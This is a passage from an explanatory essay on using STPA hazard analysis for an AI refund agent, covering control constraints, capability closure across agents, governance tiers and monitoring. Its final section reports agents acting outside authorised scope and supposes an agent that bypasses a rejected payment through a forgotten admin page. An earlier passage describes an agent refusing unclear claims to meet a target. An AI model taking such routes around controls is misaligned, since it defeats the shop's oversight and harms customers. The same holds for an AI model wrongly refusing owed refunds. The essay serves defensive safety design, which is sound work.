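In the last step, the analysts look for why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would have no effect. For example, the agent may correctly refund a customer whose card account has since closed. The bank returns the money to the shop, but the case software still lists the claim as paid. To prevent this, the shop can keep the case open until the bank confirms that the customer has the money.

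Some causes lie higher up in the control structure. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 disputes a week and can properly settle 800 of them alone. The manager tells the engineers that the agent must close 85% without an operator. The engineers now have to keep another 50 disputes a week away from the operators, and the easiest way is to have the agent refuse unclear claims. If half of those 50 customers are owed money, £60 on average, they lose £1,500 a week in total, which looks like a saving in the shop's accounts.

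This can happen without anyone intending it. The manager wants shorter queues, the engineers want to meet the target, and the agent follows its new instructions, so it would pass a test against them. Rasmussen described this kind of drift.

A target is also a command, so the analysts can give it a constraint. A refusal might count towards the 85% only if the evidence supports it, and the shop could estimate how many refusals meet this test by having someone review a random sample. The finance department could calculate the figure rather than the manager, who has an interest in the result. The calls to refused customers would show whether the constraint works, but a busy shop will drop them in December because nothing visible happens when they stop. The finance department could therefore publish the closure rate only with the number of calls next to it.

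### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

The closest published example to a refund desk is the calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The agent can list appointments, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

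The researchers listed what users and colleagues value, defined losses based on those values, and derived two requirements. Emails must not contain private information unless the user agrees, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about any change. They then translated the requirements into rules that software can check before it executes each request. The software can forbid an action, require it, allow it without confirmation or ask the user first. Requiring an action is useful because ordinary permissions can't deal with a missing one. A shop could require that each refusal be followed by a message telling the customer how to reach an operator.

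Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in a formal model, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a few successful test conversations, but it applies to the model, not to working software, which the researchers still planned to build. The result also assumes that every piece of data has the right label. If the calendar labels the medical appointment as public, the rules will let the agent mention it.

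In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. They tested the prompts on an invented intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple arrangement with one controller, and the researchers left systems with several agents, or with people and AI sharing control, for later work. A refund desk always has shared control and may have several agents.

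Language models can also help with the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through the checklist of unsafe commands. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, suggests that a systematic method would let them take over more of the work from human experts. But a model used in this way becomes part of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and identified hazards such as a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors, or a tampered description that steers the analysis. It derived 21 principles for what such a tool writes and 8 for the software and procedures around it, each enforced at a specific place in the code. A shop should also not use the same model to run the refund desk and analyse it, since the model could overlook the same problem in both roles.

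None of these results shows that STPA prevents failures. They consist of hazards, causes, prompts, rules and a check of a formal model, and evidence of prevention would have to come from processes in use. Mylius concludes that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, claim that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. That is a good kind of test, but the claim comes from the method's developers, and a company may still not remove the causes that an analysis finds.

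A company with many similar support desks could directly test whether STPA prevents errors. It could randomly choose half the desks to do an STPA before introducing an agent, and give the others the same time and money for an ordinary risk review. Six months later, reviewers who didn't know which desks had used STPA could count the wrong refusals and wrong payments in each group. Without such a comparison, the case for STPA rests on its logic and its record of finding causes. That is probably enough to justify a few days' work on a refund process, but not to treat the finished table as proof of safety.

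### How two safe agents can reach a forbidden result

Suppose the shop uses two agents. One updates customers' bank details, and the other pays refunds to the account on file. The first agent can't move money, and the second can't choose where it goes. But if a thief persuades the first to enter his account number, the second will send him the customer's refund.

In *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), Cosimo Spera of Minerva CQ, a company that sells AI for customer service, puts this problem in formal terms. Let *A* and *B* be the capabilities of two agents, and let *F* be the set of forbidden results. The closure cl(*A*) contains everything that an agent with the capabilities *A* can reach, directly or by combining them. The agent is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. Two safe agents can still be unsafe together, because

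cl(*A* ∪ *B*) can contain more than cl(*A*) and cl(*B*) combined.

This happens when a result needs one capability from each agent. In Spera's example of a telecom company, one agent can read billing histories and the other can read payment records. He assumes that the two capabilities together, but neither alone, allow someone to export customers' data in bulk, which is forbidden. Testing each agent separately can't reveal this, however thorough the tests are. The company has to check the combination before it lets both agents work on the same case.

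The paper's argument is sound, but one of its main examples is flawed. The paper describes three agents as individually safe, although each can classify a request and look up a customer. Under the paper's rules, those two capabilities give an agent access to both kinds of record, and so to the forbidden export, which would make each agent unsafe on its own.

The closure also shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that needed several capabilities together. Most useful work has such steps, so the figure doesn't measure danger. He estimates that his method would be worth a net $20.7 million a year to a large telecom company, but acknowledges that the business case contains no production measurements.

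The calculation also depends on somebody writing down in advance which combinations are dangerous. STPA can help find them, because a diagram of the control structure would show that both of the shop's agents affect where a refund goes. The shop could then have the payment system hold a refund if the customer's bank account details have changed in the past week. This would delay payment to honest customers who have just switched banks, so an operator should be able to release the money after checking who they are.

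### Where the company's reach ends

The shop can impose that delay because it owns both agents. It has less influence over the carrier's agent, and even less over a customer's. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example in the refund process | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
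| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | The shop's refund agent and its bank-details agent | Change either agent or withdraw its permissions |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreed framework | The shop's agent and the carrier's agent on a shared marketplace | Control its own agent and negotiate common rules, such as what "delivered" means |
| Open environments | Nobody with authority over all the agents | The shop's agent and a customer's own agent | Limit its own side and verify what the other agent claims |

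Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment. This may not hold for a shop with a public chat window. A customer's agent can type into the same box as a customer, so the shop may enter the open tier without deciding to or even noticing.

Most of the constraints in the refund table still work. The payment system rejects an excessive refund whether a person or an agent asked for it. The feedback is less robust because a customer's agent might accept a refusal without telling her, so the shop's follow-up call should go to the customer herself. If thousands of customers use the same agent and it misreads the shop's rules, their claims could also arrive together and overload the operators, as happened to Waymo's operators in the blackout.

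The shop can't test or correct a customer's agent, and may not know whom it represents. Reid and colleagues argue that controls in the open tier increasingly depend on shared standards and public infrastructure, such as a reliable way to identify agents. Until that exists, the shop can have the customer log in herself to confirm sensitive requests, such as a change of bank details, though this makes using an agent less convenient.

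### If the agent doesn't keep to its constraints

The main objection to this approach is that a constraint protects people only if it holds. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope, according to the research organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

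Leveson and Thomas anticipate part of the objection. They write that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and they expect analysts to consider what happens when a controller ignores a command. An analyst who follows them would assume that the refund agent sometimes disregards its instructions, so every enforcer in the refund table is either a person or software outside the model.

But the analysis covers only the routes that somebody has drawn. The payment system might enforce the cap while a forgotten administration page still accepts refunds of any size. If the payment system rejects an agent's request and the agent looks for another way to issue the refund, it could find that page. Until somebody adds the page to the structure, the shop depends on the agent to stop and tell an operator when it can't finish a task within its authority.

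The model's conduct is therefore a constraint in its own right, even though its enforcer is weak. The developer can train a model to respect its limits, and the shop can choose a model partly on this basis and test it before deployment. Testers could give the agent a valid claim that the payment system wrongly rejects, and leave a forbidden way to pay it open in a test copy of the shop's software. The agent passes if it escalates the claim and fails if it pays the customer by the forbidden route, even though the amount is correct.

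The agent might behave differently once it is in use, so the shop also needs a feedback signal. Every night, a separate program can compare every payment from the shop's accounts with the requests that the payment system approved. A payment without a matching request means that a person or an agent has used a route outside the control structure.

A more capable model could reduce this risk or increase it, because it may be better both at understanding its limits and at finding ways around them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. The shop would find it hard to measure whether its safeguards do so, but it can at least repeat the analysis and the test with the forbidden route each time the model changes, including when the supplier changes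 it without being asked.
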